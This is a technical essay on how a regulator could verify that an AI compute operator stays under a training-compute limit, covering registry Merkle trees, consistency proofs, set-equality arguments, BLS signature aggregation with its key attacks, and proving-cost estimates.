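In a sorted tree, nothing lies between two neighbouring entries, so if 7 and 9 are next to each other, 8 cannot be on the list. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) explains how a dishonest builder can exploit this by putting 7 next to 9 and hiding 8 elsewhere in the tree. The builder can then prove both that 8 is on the list and that it isn't. Storing at each node the smallest and largest entries below it prevents this. Sorted trees are also awkward to update, because a new entry at the front shifts all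 the others, so the builder must rehash the whole tree.

A sparse tree has a place for every possible output of the hash function, usually 2^256 of them, and nearly all are empty. The hash of a chip's key determines the chip's place, so proving that the chip is absent means proving that its place is empty, as iden3 explains. Proofs are longer than in a dense tree. According to *Optimizing sparse Merkle trees*, a simple implementation needs 256 hashes for each entry. Checking 100,000 chips one at a time would take 25.6 million hashes, compared with 1.7 million in a dense tree.

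A regulator could use proofs of absence to find missing readings, but it would have to ask about each of the 100,000 chips. The operator would put its readings in a sparse tree, and the regulator would ask whether a particular chip was in it. *CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for clinical research, which combines sparse trees with zero-knowledge proofs so that a participant can find out whether a published result used their data. Each answer covers one person, and someone has to ask for it, which is the same weakness that exchange customers face.

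A dense tree is therefore the better choice for the threshold proof, which has to go through every entry anyway. A registrar that also wanted short proofs of absence could build a sparse tree from the same list, and a regulator with the list could rebuild both trees to check that they match.

### The operator must not choose the root

None of these rules helps if the operator supplies the root. Acme could build its own tree containing only chips 0, 1, 2 and 4, with the correct prefixes, empty leaves and count. It could then produce a valid proof that every chip in the tree contributed exactly one reading, even though the tree does not list every registered chip.

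The registry root has to be a public input to the proof. If it were private, the proof would show only that the readings cover some list, which is always true because the operator can write a list to fit its readings. An operator can also put its own root in a public field, so the regulator's software should take the root from the registrar's signed statement and ignore any root that arrives with the proof.

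This check is still necessary even with a better tree. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* distinguishes weak soundness, which holds only if the root was computed correctly, from strong soundness, which holds even if an adversary chose the root. With strong soundness, nobody can prove both that a chip is on a list and that it isn't. But Acme's four-chip list contains no such contradiction, so strong soundness would not rule it out.

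### Different roots for different parties

A registrar can cheat too. Suppose a national registrar wants to protect a domestic company under a treaty. It gives the country's own inspectors a root covering all 100,000 chips and the treaty body a root covering only 80,000. The inspectors sample some chips on site and find them all on their list. The treaty body receives a coverage proof that matches its root. Both roots have valid signatures, and neither party sees a problem.

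Certificate Transparency has the same weakness. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can defeat auditing by showing different versions of the log to different people. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave remedies out of their specification, but their design provides most of what a remedy needs.

Each log periodically signs a statement containing its root, the number of entries and the time. A registrar can still sign two different roots for the same operator and quarter, but if the inspectors and the treaty body compare their statements and find both, they have evidence of fraud that the registrar cannot disown. They have to compare them because neither statement looks wrong by itself. This should be easier for a treaty than for the web, since a few governments can exchange roots at a meeting or publish them in an official journal.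 Laurie and colleagues also limit how often a log may sign new roots, because a log could otherwise give each user a different root and use it to track them. If a registrar may sign only one root per operator per quarter, it cannot justify signing a second.

Roots from different dates will differ even if everyone is honest, so comparing them requires a consistency proof. IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft standard that uses similar logs, explains that such a proof shows that a newer version of a log extends an older one. This works only if nobody edits old entries, but a chip registry has to record when chips leave. A registrar could solve this by keeping a log of events, with each departure added as a new entry, and building each quarter's tree from that log.

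Acme's log would have four events by January, one for each of its first four chips, and seven by the end of March, after chip 1 left and chips 4 and 5 arrived. Laurie and colleagues give an example of a tree that grows from four leaves to seven in the same way. The consistency proof is a single hash that covers the three new leaves. An inspector combines it with the January root and compares the result with the March root. For a log of 100,000 events, the proof needs at most 18 hashes.

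Consistency proofs keep a registrar from deleting a chip's record without detection, but they don't stop it from adding a false event, such as a record that chip 3 was destroyed. The false record would stay in the log, so an inspector who found chip 3 still running could cite it as evidence.

They also do nothing about a chip that was never logged. "Certificate Transparency" expects browsers to reject unlogged certificates eventually, which gives website owners a strong reason to log theirs. An operator close to its limit has the opposite incentive, because an unregistered chip still works and does not count towards the total.

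### Fixing the root for a quarter

A registrar's signature on an old root stays valid, so an operator could present an outdated root. If 20,000 chips arrive on 1 March and each runs at 10^15 operations per second until the end of the month, they could perform 5.4×10^25 operations, more than half of the 10^26 limit. A proof against the January root would leave out all of these operations.

Certificate Transparency limits staleness with a "maximum merge delay". When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt and must add the certificate to its tree within this delay. The latest signed root must also be no older than the delay, so a log with no new entries must re-sign its old root with a new timestamp. A chip registrar could issue similar receipts, and a receipt for a chip that never appeared in the tree would be evidence against the registrar.

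The delay creates a gap at the end of the quarter. With a seven-day delay, a root signed at midnight on 31 March could miss chips that arrived in the last week. Twenty thousand such chips could already have performed 1.2×10^25 operations.

The registrar also has to decide which day's list to use, and no single day is enough. Acme's list on 1 January leaves out chips 4 and 5, while its list on 31 March leaves out chip 1, which worked until 10 February. The list for the quarter has to include every chip that was on the registry at any time during it, however the operator then accounts for chips that joined or left partway through. No published procedure covers this for chips, but the following steps would work:

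1. After the quarter ends, the registrar waits until the merge delay has passed.
2. It lists every chip that entered on or before 31 March and had not left before 1 January.
3. It builds the tree and signs a statement with the root, the operator, the quarter, the number of places and the number of chips.
4. The regulator and any other observers compare their copies of the statement and check it against the event log.
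5. The operator makes its proof, and the regulator's software accepts it only if it verifies against the root in that statement.

Registrars will sometimes make mistakes, so they need a way to correct a root. If a delivery record turns up in May for a chip that arrived in February, the registrar should sign a new statement that identifies the one it replaces, and the operator should prove its claim again. The regulator has to keep a record of replaced roots, because the old proof will still verify against the old root.

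## Proving that the reporting chips are exactly the registered chips

The regulator has a signed root, the number of chips registered under it and the quarter it covers. The operator has to show that the readings in its total came from exactly those chips, with each chip counted once. It can do this by reading the whole registry inside the proof, by counting distinct entries, or by comparing two lists at a random point. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, reading the whole registry is the simplest method and probably the best. The other two methods are useful when the lists are in different orders or when several data centres each prove a part.

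### The formal statement

No published design states this relation for a compute threshold, so the version below is assembled from the parts already described.

The public inputs, which both sides know, are:

- ρ, the registry root, and N, the number of chips, both taken from the registrar's signed statement
- t, the reporting period
- L, the limit

The private inputs, which only the operator knows in full, are:

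- the registry entries e₀ to e_{N−1}, where entry eᵢ contains the position i, the public key pkᵢ and the chip's maximum rate
- one reading xᵢ for each entry
- one signature σᵢ for each reading

The relation holds if all four of these conditions do:

1. The entries, followed by "empty" markers in the unused places, hash to ρ.
2. For every i from 0 to N−1, σᵢ is a valid signature under pkᵢ on the pair (t, xᵢ).
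3. Every xᵢ lies between 0 and the most that chip could have done in the period.
4. x₀ + x₁ + … + x_{N−1} < L.

The words "for every i" make the proof cover every registered chip. In the flawed relation from the 20,000-chip example, the operator chose which readings to include, and the proof checked only those. Here the registry determines which readings are required. Each of the 20,000 chips has a position in the registry, and the operator cannot produce a proof if any position lacks a signature.

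Condition 3 keeps a faulty or forged reading from wrapping round and acting as a negative number. It also limits the sum for 100,000 chips, at no more than 7.8×10^21 operations each, to 7.8×10^26, which fits in 90 bits. Some fast proof systems compute with 31-bit numbers, so they would have to split each reading into chunks and carry between them.

Petrie and colleagues calculate a total differently. In their design, each chip attaches a receipt to whatever it computes, recording how much work went into it. A checker can start from a finished model, follow the receipts back to the random numbers that training began with, and add up the work they record. The trail includes every chip that worked on that model and no others, so receipts suit a limit on one model better than a limit on a fleet. The checker must also track receipts carefully to avoid double-counting, because many later results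 depend on the same earlier one. Usage counters don't have this problem, since each operation adds to only one chip's counter.

### Reading the whole registry

Many proof systems express a relation as a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. For a full pass, the circuit works through the registry in order:

1. It takes entry i, checks that its position field is i, and hashes it to get the leaf Lᵢ.
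2. It takes one reading, checks the signature under the key in that entry, and checks the reading's range.
3. It adds the reading to a running total.
4. After the last entry, it hashes the leaves in pairs up to the top, compares the result with ρ, and compares the total with L.

A tree with N leaves has N − 1 inner nodes, so the circuit needs 2N − 1 hashes, or 199,999 for 100,000 chips. Padding the tree to 131,072 places raises this to only 200,006, because the hashes of empty branches never change and the circuit can store them as constants. Separate inclusion proofs would take 18 hashes per chip, including the leaf hash, or 1.8 million in all, because they repeatedly recompute the same nodes near the top.

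The full pass needs no separate set-equality argument as long as each reading is paired with its registry entry. Readings will arrive in some other order, but the operator can sort them on its own computers before it starts the proof. It doesn't have to prove the sort was correct, because a reading in the wrong place fails the signature check. If Acme puts chip 2's reading in position 3, the circuit checks chip 2's signature against pk₃ and rejects it.

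This check catches a single reading used for two chips, but not a registry that lists the same key twice. The same reading would fit both positions, which merely overstates the total if the second entry is an extra, but hides a chip if the second entry replaced that chip's entry. The registrar should therefore reject repeated keys when it builds the tree.

A chip that signs two readings for the same quarter is more dangerous. If it signs one in February and another at the end of March, the operator can use the February figure. The relation above would accept it, since it requires only one valid reading per chip and cannot detect that a higher one exists. The chip itself has to prevent this by signing only one reading per period, after the period closes.

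### Counting distinct entries

If a registry has N entries and the operator presents N different ones, it has presented them all. To prove it has done this, the operator gives an inclusion proof for each reading's entry and shows that no two entries are the same.

Checking every pair among 100,000 chips would take about five billion comparisons. Sorting the entries by position cuts this to 99,999, because the operator only has to show that each position is higher than the one before. Each comparison is a small range proof that the difference between the two positions, minus one, is not negative.

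Suppose the positions are p₁ < p₂ < … < p_N, all between 0 and N − 1. The lowest is at least 0, so the next is at least 1, and so on up to the last, which is at least N − 1. If any position were higher than its minimum, the last would exceed N − 1, so the positions must be exactly 0, 1, 2, …, N − 1. If Acme leaves out chips 3 and 5 and repeats chips 2 and 4, its positions are 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, and the check fails at the second 2.

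But by then the operator has gone through the whole registry in order and done nine times as much hashing as a full pass needs. Counting makes sense mainly where something else already requires an inclusion proof for every chip.

Counting also depends heavily on N, the number of registered chips. If Acme could supply N itself, it could declare N = 4 and submit positions 0 to 3. The check would pass, because these are four distinct members of the registry in increasing order and the count matches. Chips 4 and 5 would be left out, and since new chips take the next free place, the omitted chips would be the newest and perhaps the busiest. A full pass would catch this lie, because four entries followed by four "empty" markers hash to a different root. With counting, the regulator can prevent it only by taking N from the registrar's statement.

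### Comparing lists in different orders

Sometimes the operator can't put the readings in registry order. It may have committed to them in a log as they arrived, or part of the proof may handle them in batches. In either case, the operator needs a set-equality argument, which usually compares two products.

Each list defines a polynomial whose roots are the list's entries. The list a₁, …, a_N gives A(r) = (r − a₁)(r − a₂)…(r − a_N). Reordering the list doesn't change the product. Two lists with different contents, including lists that differ only in how often a value appears, give different polynomials, because a polynomial over a field factors in only one way. So the operator and regulator can pick a random r, compute both products and compare two numbers instead of two lists.

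Take a registry of {3, 7, 12, 20} and do all arithmetic modulo 101. The operator drops chip 20 and reports chip 12 twice, giving {3, 7, 12, 12}. At r = 50:

- Registry: 47 × 43 × 38 × 30 ≡ 29
- Reports: 47 × 43 × 38 × 38 ≡ 30

The numbers differ, so the check exposes the fraud. To find the values of r that would miss it, subtract one product from the other:

(r − 3)(r − 7)(r − 12) × [(r − 20) − (r − 12)] = −8(r − 3)(r − 7)(r − 12)

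This is zero only when r is 3, 7 or 12. A random r therefore misses the fraud 3 times in 101.

The general bound follows in the same way. Both polynomials start with r^N, so those terms cancel and the difference has degree at most N − 1. A non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most N − 1 roots, so a check at a random r from a field of size p misses the fraud with probability at most (N − 1)/p. The example reaches that limit because every chip on both lists is a value of r at which the difference is zero. The fewer chips an operator swaps, the closer the error probability comes to the limit.

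For 100,000 chips, N is about 2^16.6. In a 254-bit field, a common size for proofs built on elliptic curves, the error is at most about 2^−237, which is negligible. In a 31-bit field it is about 2^−14, or one chance in 21,000.

Provers that use 31-bit fields, because processors handle them quickly, solve this problem with an extension field, which treats several small numbers as one larger number, much as a complex number combines two real ones. The lists stay in the small field, and only r and the products move to the larger one. With a degree-4 extension, r has about 124 bits and the error falls to 2^−107. leanEthereum's *leanMultisig*, the January 2026 documentation for a prover of digital signatures, describes a degree-5 extension, which would reduce the error of this check to about 2^−138.

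A real entry takes ten 31-bit numbers, nine for the 256-bit key and one for the position. The operator can compress these numbers c₀, …, c₉ into one by drawing a second random number α and computing c₀ + αc₁ + α²c₂ + … + α⁹c₉. This multiplies the bound on the error by about nine, which weakens the bound by roughly three bits.

The registry's side of the product check must still be tied to the root. If the list of entries is private, the circuit has to hash all of it. But if the regulator holds the full list, it can calculate the registry's product itself with 100,000 multiplications, and the operator can leave the tree out of the proof.

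### The random number has to come last

An operator that knows r in advance can choose false reports that pass the check. If r is 3, the registry's product is zero, and so is the product of any list containing 3, so the operator could report {3, 3, 3, 3} and pass. The operator can also cheat when r is not in the registry. At r = 50, the registry's product is 29, and the invented list {3, 7, 21, 49} gives 47 × 43 × 29 × 1, which is also 29 modulo 101.

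Both lists must therefore be fixed before anyone draws r. The registrar has already fixed the registry, so in practice the operator only has to commit to the reports. The regulator could then send a random number to use as r, but most systems avoid this exchange by hashing everything committed so far and using the result. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019), a widely used proof system, derives its random values from the prover's commitments and the public inputs. A coverage proof should likewise hash the registry root, N, the period and the commitment to the reports. If the hash left out the commitment to the reports, the operator could work out r first and choose its reports afterwards.

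Hashing gives a dishonest operator unlimited attempts, since any small change to its commitment produces a new r. Suppose it reports 80,000 chips correctly and fills the other 20,000 places with repeats. In a 31-bit field, about one r in 27,000 would hide the repeats, so at one attempt per second the operator would need seven or eight hours on average. Neff (2001), in *A Verifiable Secret Shuffle and its Application to E-Voting*, warned about this kind of offline search but concluded that his error probability was small enough to withstand it. The 124-bit extension also withstands it, since a trillion attempts per second for a year would give the operator a chance of around one in eight trillion.

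### Earlier uses of the product check

Computer scientists compared lists regardless of order long before anyone applied the idea to zero-knowledge proofs. For use in distributed computing, Lipton (1989) showed in *Fingerprinting Sets* how to compute hashes that are the same for every ordering of a set.

Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor used a related idea in the early 1990s to check memory. A small trusted processor stores its data in a large memory that might be faulty or hostile. It keeps one fingerprint of the set of records it has written and another of the set it has read back. Each record contains an address, a value and a time. If the memory returns an old value or loses one, the two sets don't match. A compute operator that drops or repeats a reading is acting like the hostile memory. Zero-knowledge provers now use this technique to show that a program ran correctly. One of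 them, Jolt, compares the sets by comparing products evaluated at a random point, because sorting inside a proof takes a lot of computation, according to its *memory checking* documentation.

The problem most similar to the registry problem comes from electronic voting. To keep votes anonymous, a server re-encrypts the encrypted votes it receives and outputs them in a different order. A dishonest server could replace some of them with votes for its preferred candidate, and nobody could tell by looking. Neff's proof compares the products of the two hidden lists at a random t. He shows that two different lists pass with probability at most (k − 1)/q for k votes and a field of size q, which is the same as the bound above.

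Bayer and Groth made such proofs much shorter in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for Correctness of a Shuffle* (2012). In their protocol, the server commits to its reordering before it sees the first random challenge. They proved and verified a shuffle of 100,000 encrypted votes in about two minutes on the hardware of the time, so proofs for lists as long as the example fleet's have been practical for over a decade.

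Gabizon and colleagues used Bayer and Groth's argument for a different purpose. A PLONK prover has to show that the output of one step in a circuit equals the input of another, which it does by showing that a particular reordering leaves a long list of values unchanged. The prover builds a column of running products that starts at 1. Each row multiplies the previous value by a term from one list and divides by a term from the other. If the lists match, the terms cancel and the column returns to 1. PLONK labels each value because the reordering must be a specific one. A registry check can leave out the labels, since any order will do as long as nothing is missing or repeated.

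### Adding reciprocals instead of multiplying

Newer systems often replace the product with a sum. *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives* (Haböck, 2023) proves that two lists of length n have the same contents exactly when the sum 1/(X + a₁) + 1/(X + a₂) + … over a list's entries is the same function of X for both lists. This holds if the field's characteristic, the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, is larger than n.

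With r − a in place of X + a, the example at r = 50 gives:

- Registry: 1/47 + 1/43 + 1/38 + 1/30 ≡ 43 + 47 + 8 + 64 ≡ 61
- Reports: 1/47 + 1/43 + 1/38 + 1/38 ≡ 43 + 47 + 8 + 8 ≡ 5

Here 1/47 means 43, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 47 modulo 101. The sum is undefined when r equals an entry on either list, so the protocol has to rule out those values of r or draw again.

Sums handle repeated values more easily than products do. Provers use them mostly for lookups, which show that every value in a column appears somewhere in a table. The prover gives each table entry a multiplicity, which is the number of times that entry appears in the column. The *LogUp* page in the documentation for Miden, another prover, reports that this method takes less work for both the prover and the verifier than running products do. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck,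 2023) reduces the extra data that the prover must commit to, leaving only the multiplicities.

An unmodified lookup does not prove coverage. The fraudulent reports {3, 7, 12, 12} pass a lookup against the registry with multiplicities of 1, 1, 2 and 0, where the 0 belongs to the missing chip. A lookup therefore has the same weakness as inclusion proofs. Haböck notes that the sets of reported and registered chips are equal only if no multiplicity is zero. Coverage requires every multiplicity to be 1, so a coverage circuit should fix them at 1 and not let the operator supply them.

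The condition on the characteristic fails in binary fields, which some fast provers use and where 1 + 1 = 0. Two copies of the same reciprocal cancel out there, so an operator could add two extra copies of a chip's reading without changing the sum. A 31-bit prime field is safe for any realistic fleet, because the operator would need about two billion copies for them to cancel. *Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp* (Eagen and Haböck, 2024) gives a modified version that also works in binary fields.

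### Splitting the proof across data centres

A large operator will want each data centre to prove its own part of the claim. Together, these proofs must cover every registered chip exactly once.

Suppose the 100,000 chips are at three sites: 45,000 at site A, 30,000 at B and 25,000 at C. If the registrar groups the chips by site, A's chips fit in the left half of the tree, which has 65,536 places, and B's and C's fit in a quarter each, with 32,768 places. Each site makes a full pass over its own branch. Its proof has three outputs: the hash at the top of the branch, the number of chips in it and a commitment to their total. A final proof then joins them:

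1. It verifies the three site proofs.
2. It hashes B's and C's branches together, hashes the result with A's, and compares it with the registry root.
3. It adds up the chip counts and compares the result with N.
4. It adds up the committed totals and shows that the sum is below L.

At 1.2×10^21 operations per chip, the whole fleet is over the limit of 10^26, but sites A and B together performed only 9×10^25. An operator might therefore want to leave out site C. It could still supply the hash of C's branch, as in an inclusion proof, and the root would be correct. The joining proof must therefore require a verified site proof for every branch. The chip count is a useful second check, since leaving out C would give 75,000 instead of 100,000. Overlaps can't occur because the branches have no places in common.

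Joining the parts inside another proof also protects the operator's privacy. The regulator sees only the final proof and doesn't learn how many chips each site has or how busy they were.

Grouping by site is inconvenient if chips often move between sites. Reciprocal sums are an alternative, because the sums for separate parts of the list add up to the sum for the whole list, however it is divided. If site A has chips 3 and 12 and site B has 7 and 20, then at r = 50 their sums are 43 + 8 = 51 and 47 + 64 ≡ 10. The total is 61, which matches the registry. If B reports chip 12 instead of chip 20, its sum becomes 55 and the total becomes 5. The check doesn't depend on which site reported a chip, but it detects when two sites report the same one.

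All the sites have to use the same r, and nobody can draw it until every site has committed to its readings, so one slow data centre would hold up the rest. SP1, a general-purpose prover made by the company Succinct, avoids this delay when it splits a long computation into pieces. Succinct's *Global Memory Argument* describes how each piece hashes its records to points on an elliptic curve and adds the points. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the records, and the scheme needs no shared random number. It assumes instead that nobody can find two different collections of records with the same sum. Succinct uses it for Blum and colleagues' memory check, but sites could fingerprint chips in the same way and prove their parts whenever they were ready.

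### What the proof would cost

Nobody has published a benchmark for this relation, but recent figures for its parts allow an estimate. Checking the signatures takes most of the computation.

The closest published workload comes from Ethereum, whose developers are planning for signatures that resist quantum computers. Ethereum's *snark aggregation* explains that no known scheme for such signatures lets them merge thousands directly, as they can now, so they built a prover that shows in one compact proof that a set of signatures is valid. In the prover's 2026 benchmarks, published in *leanVM*, an Apple M4 Max laptop can prove 1,426 signatures per second without using its graphics processor, and the proof for a batch of 1,550 is 327 kibibytes. leanEthereum reported 554 per second in January on the same type of machine, so the speed more than doubled within the year.

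At 1,426 signatures per second, 100,000 signatures take about 70 seconds and a million take about 12 minutes. The operator then has to join 65 batches for 100,000 chips, or 646 for a million. leanEthereum's January figure for joining two proofs was 1.35 seconds. The later benchmark gives 0.22 seconds for absorbing a single earlier proof, which suggests a little under half a second for two.

The registry tree takes less computation to prove. If the tree uses SHA-256, hashing each leaf or inner node takes two compressions, which are runs of the hash's internal step. The prefix byte makes an inner node slightly too long for one. A tree of 100,000 chips therefore needs about 400,000 compressions. Rothblum reports that a new prover called Flock can prove 42,100 SHA-256 compressions per second on one processor core, and more than 660,000 per second on ten cores with a different hash function, BLAKE3.

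| Part of the proof | 100,000 chips | One million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, one laptop | 70 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Joining the batches | 30 to 90 seconds | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Registry tree, SHA-256 on one core | 10 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Registry tree, BLAKE3 on ten cores | Under 1 second | 6 seconds |

On these figures, one laptop could prove coverage for 100,000 chips in under three minutes and for a million in under half an hour. The sums, range checks and any product check add comparatively little time. The total computation would be negligible for an operator with a data centre and three months between reports.

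The estimate is optimistic in some respects. An operator needs a prover that hides its inputs, but a system built to combine Ethereum's signatures doesn't have to, because those signatures are public. The estimate also uses different provers for the signatures and the tree, and linking their proofs would take extra work. A registrar could avoid this by building the tree with Poseidon2, a hash function designed for use inside proofs. leanEthereum's prover handled 560,000 Poseidon2 hashes per second on a laptop, enough to process the tree for 100,000 chips in about a second. Cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in Poseidon2 than in SHA-256, so a cautious registrar might publish a tree built with each.

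The choice of signature scheme matters more. The benchmark uses XMSS, a hash-based scheme, in a form chosen to reduce the computation needed for proving, and chip makers may prefer an established standard. In *Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, remix7531 (2026) ran one such standard, SLH-DSA, through a general-purpose prover to test whether it would be practical for Bitcoin. Based on the scheme's parameters, checking one SLH-DSA signature takes roughly 2,200 SHA-256 compressions. At Flock's single-core speed, 100,000 chips would take about an hour and a half, and a million would take about 15 hours. That is still practical for a quarterly report, especially if the operator splits the work across many cores.

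An operator could avoid most of the proving work by running the same four checks in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields its code and data from the machine's owner. The saving would be large, since Rothblum reports that proving a SHA-256 hash takes about 170 times as much work as computing it. Ansari lists a limit on total training compute among the properties that such hardware might verify, but judges that versions on AI accelerators still need research before governments could rely on them. The regulator would also have to trust the hardware's maker and trust that the hardware resists tampering. Since proving takes only minutes, the saving is hardly worth that extra trust.

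## Tying every reading to its chip's key

A set-equality argument can show that the operator's list contains all 100,000 registered keys, each exactly once, but it compares only identities, and registry entries have no field for usage. An operator with 20,000 chips to hide could keep all 100,000 keys on its list and report zero usage for those 20,000. The identities would match, and the total would again be 9.6×10^25.

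Signatures solve this problem because the proof accepts a number next to a key only if that key's signature covers both the number and the reporting period. The full-pass proof checks 100,000 such signatures one by one, which takes up most of its computation. Some signature schemes let anyone merge many signatures into one, and checking the merged signature can by itself reveal that a chip is missing.

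### Adding signatures together

The best-known scheme of this kind is BLS, which Boneh, Lynn and Shacham invented in 2001. A chip's private key is a number sk, and its public key pk is sk · g, where g is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute sk from sk · g. To sign a message m, the chip hashes it to a point H(m) on a second curve and multiplies that point by its private key, giving the signature σ = sk · H(m).

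The checker uses a pairing, a function e that takes one point from each curve and satisfies e(a·P, b·Q) = e(P, Q)^(ab). A genuine signature therefore satisfies

e(g, σ) = e(pk, H(m)),

because both sides equal e(g, H(m))^sk.

If several chips sign the same message, their signatures add up to (sk₀ + sk₁ + …) · H(m). Their public keys add up to (sk₀ + sk₁ + …) · g, called the aggregate key. One check with two pairings then verifies all the signatures together.

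Suppose Acme's six chips have the private keys 4, 9, 2, 7, 5 and 12 (real keys have about 77 digits), and each signs the message "first quarter of 2027". The signatures add up to 39 · H(m) and the public keys to 39 · g, so the check passes. If the chips with keys 7 and 12 don't sign, the signatures add up to only 20 · H(m), and the check against 39 · g fails.

The regulator can compute 39 · g by adding the six public keys on the registry. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) point out in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* that a checker can compute the aggregate key before it knows the message, and doesn't need the individual keys afterwards. A registrar could therefore publish the aggregate key in its signed statement, next to the registry root.

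Proving coverage requires a signature that fails if even one registered chip is absent. Blockchain designers usually see this strictness as a defect. Garg, Jain and colleagues make that objection to signatures requiring all members in *hinTS*, which presents a scheme for signing by part of a group.

Verifying a signature is also fast, taking 2.7 milliseconds on a typical laptop according to *BLS Signatures*, a draft specification (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). Creating one takes 0.37 milliseconds, ten times as long as with ECDSA, a common alternative, but a chip would do it only once a quarter.

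### Keys that cancel other keys

An operator that can register any key it chooses can defeat this check with a rogue-key attack. Suppose it registers chip 5 last. The other five private keys add up to 27, which the operator doesn't know, but it can add up the five public keys to get the point 27 · g. It picks 10 and registers 10 · g − 27 · g as chip 5's public key. All six public keys now add up to 10 · g, so the operator can use 10 as the private key to sign for the whole fleet without any chip taking part.

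The usual remedy is a proof of possession. Before registering a key, the registrar requires a signature on the public key, made with the matching private key and a separate hash function. The operator can't produce this signature because its rogue private key is 10 − 27 and it doesn't know the 27. The draft by Boneh and colleagues requires this step for the fast check and states that the check gives no security against forgery without it. According to *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession*, standards for registering public keys already require such proofs, so the step would be familiar to a registrar.

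A proof of possession doesn't stop two keys from cancelling each other. *0* (Nguyen, 2021) describes a "splitting zero" attack, in which an attacker creates one key pair from a random number x and another from −x. Both are ordinary keys that pass the test, but their signatures on any shared message add up to zero. If chips 3 and 4 had such keys, the merged signature would be the same whether both signed or neither did. Ethereum's bug bounty programme paid Nguyen $35,000 for this and related bugs.

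Under the 2026 draft, checkers reject a group of keys that adds up to zero on one message. That check misses cancelling keys here, because every chip signs the same message and the other chips' keys keep the total away from zero. Searching the registry for cancelling keys isn't practical either. Nguyen notes that three or more keys can also cancel, and that finding such a set among many is a hard problem.

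The better defence for chips is to control where their keys come from. Each chip should generate its own key at random, and the manufacturer should certify that it did. This also covers a gap in the proof of possession, which shows that somebody holds the private key but not that a chip does. A manufacturer that loaded keys from outside could include two that cancel each other out, and the operator could then leave out both chips without knowing either private key.

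### Each chip has a different secret number

The fast check works only if all the chips sign the same message. It can show that every chip reported for the quarter, but not what any of them reported. Once each message contains a different reading, the check becomes

e(g, σ) = e(pk₀, H(m₀)) · e(pk₁, H(m₁)) · …

with one pairing per chip and one for the merged signature. At roughly 1.35 milliseconds each, 100,001 pairings take a little over two minutes. The time is tolerable, but the regulator would need all the messages, and they contain the readings that the operator wants to hide.

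The chips could sign commitments instead. This combines BLS with the published commitments that Provisions uses for exchange balances, and nobody appears to have proposed it for compute:

1. Each chip makes a Pedersen commitment to its reading and signs the commitment together with the period. It gives the operator the reading, the random number behind the commitment, and the signature.
2. The operator merges the signatures and sends the regulator the result with all 100,000 commitments, which take up about 4.8 megabytes.
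3. The regulator matches each commitment to a key on the registry and checks the merged signature.
4. The regulator adds up the commitments, and the operator supplies one range proof that the hidden total is below the limit.

A missing chip would leave a key with no commitment. Cancelling keys x and −x would no longer work, because they cancel only on identical messages. The operator also doesn't have to prove any signatures in zero knowledge, but the regulator has to hold every key and spend two minutes checking.

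### A permissioned vector commitment

Mohamed and Karame found a more compact method. To defend against secret deals between exchanges and customers, they use a list, called a permissioned vector commitment, that the exchange keeps but can change only with a customer's signature. Below, the operator takes the place of the exchange and chips take the place of customers.

A vector commitment is a short value that fixes an ordered list. This one treats the N numbers on a list as the values of a polynomial at N fixed points. The commitment is the polynomial's value at another point, τ, multiplied by g. Nobody may know τ, because anyone who did could forge proofs. The operator keeps three commitments:

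- S commits to the chips' private keys, skᵢ.
- V commits to their values, vᵢ, which here are the usage counters.
- F links the two by committing to the products skᵢ · vᵢ.

The operator can build S without learning any private key, because each chip publishes its own contribution already multiplied by g.

When the reporting period E ends, chip i signs the amount δᵢ by which its counter has risen:

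σᵢ = skᵢ · (H(E) + δᵢ · ℓᵢ(τ) · ĝ)

Here ĝ is a fixed point on the second curve, and ℓᵢ is the polynomial that equals 1 at chip i's point and 0 at every other chip's. The first term is an ordinary BLS signature on a shared message, the period. The second term puts the chip's number in the chip's position. When the operator adds the signatures, the first terms combine into one signature under the aggregate key, and the second terms form a commitment, F_E, to the products skᵢ · δᵢ. This avoids the problem of each chip having a different secret message. In the full version, each chip also signs a fresh random number that hides its update.

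The table follows four of Acme's chips through one period.

| Chip | Key (S) | Old counter | Signed update | New counter (V) | Change in F | New F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 40 | 440 |
| 1 | 9 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| 2 | 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 7 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 105 | 525 |

An auditor, in this case the regulator, sees only commitments to these columns and makes five checks:

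1. The operator supplies an aggregate key and a commitment to a participation bitmask, a list with a 1 for each chip that signed and a 0 for each that didn't. The auditor checks a proof that the list contains only 0s and 1s and that the aggregate key is the sum of the keys marked 1.
2. The auditor checks the merged signature with e(g, σ) = e(apk, H(E)) · e(F_E, ĝ), where apk is the aggregate key. This ties the changes in F to the chips that signed.
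3. The auditor adds F_E to the old F and checks that key times counter equals the new F in every position. A polynomial is zero at all N points exactly when x^N − 1 divides it, so the operator supplies the quotient and the auditor checks a single equation.
4. The auditor checks that S has only gained keys since the last period, and that no existing key has changed or disappeared.
5. The auditor checks the total and a range proof on the counters. At these particular N points, the polynomial's value at zero is the average of the list, so a proof of that one value gives the total.

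If Acme tries to keep chip 3's counter at 60, check 3 compares 7 × 60 = 420 with 525 and fails. Acme could make the numbers match by changing 105 to 0 in F_E, but then the merged signature would fail check 2.

Mohamed and Karame tested their system with 2^16 (65,536) participants on a server with two 64-core processors:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Registration, for each participant | 28 seconds |
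| Registration, for the provider, per participant | 420 milliseconds on one core, 18 on 32 cores |
| Creating the proof for auditors | 4 seconds on one core, 1 second on 32 cores |
| Creating proofs for individual participants | 3.7 seconds |
| Checking the auditors' proof | About 70 milliseconds |

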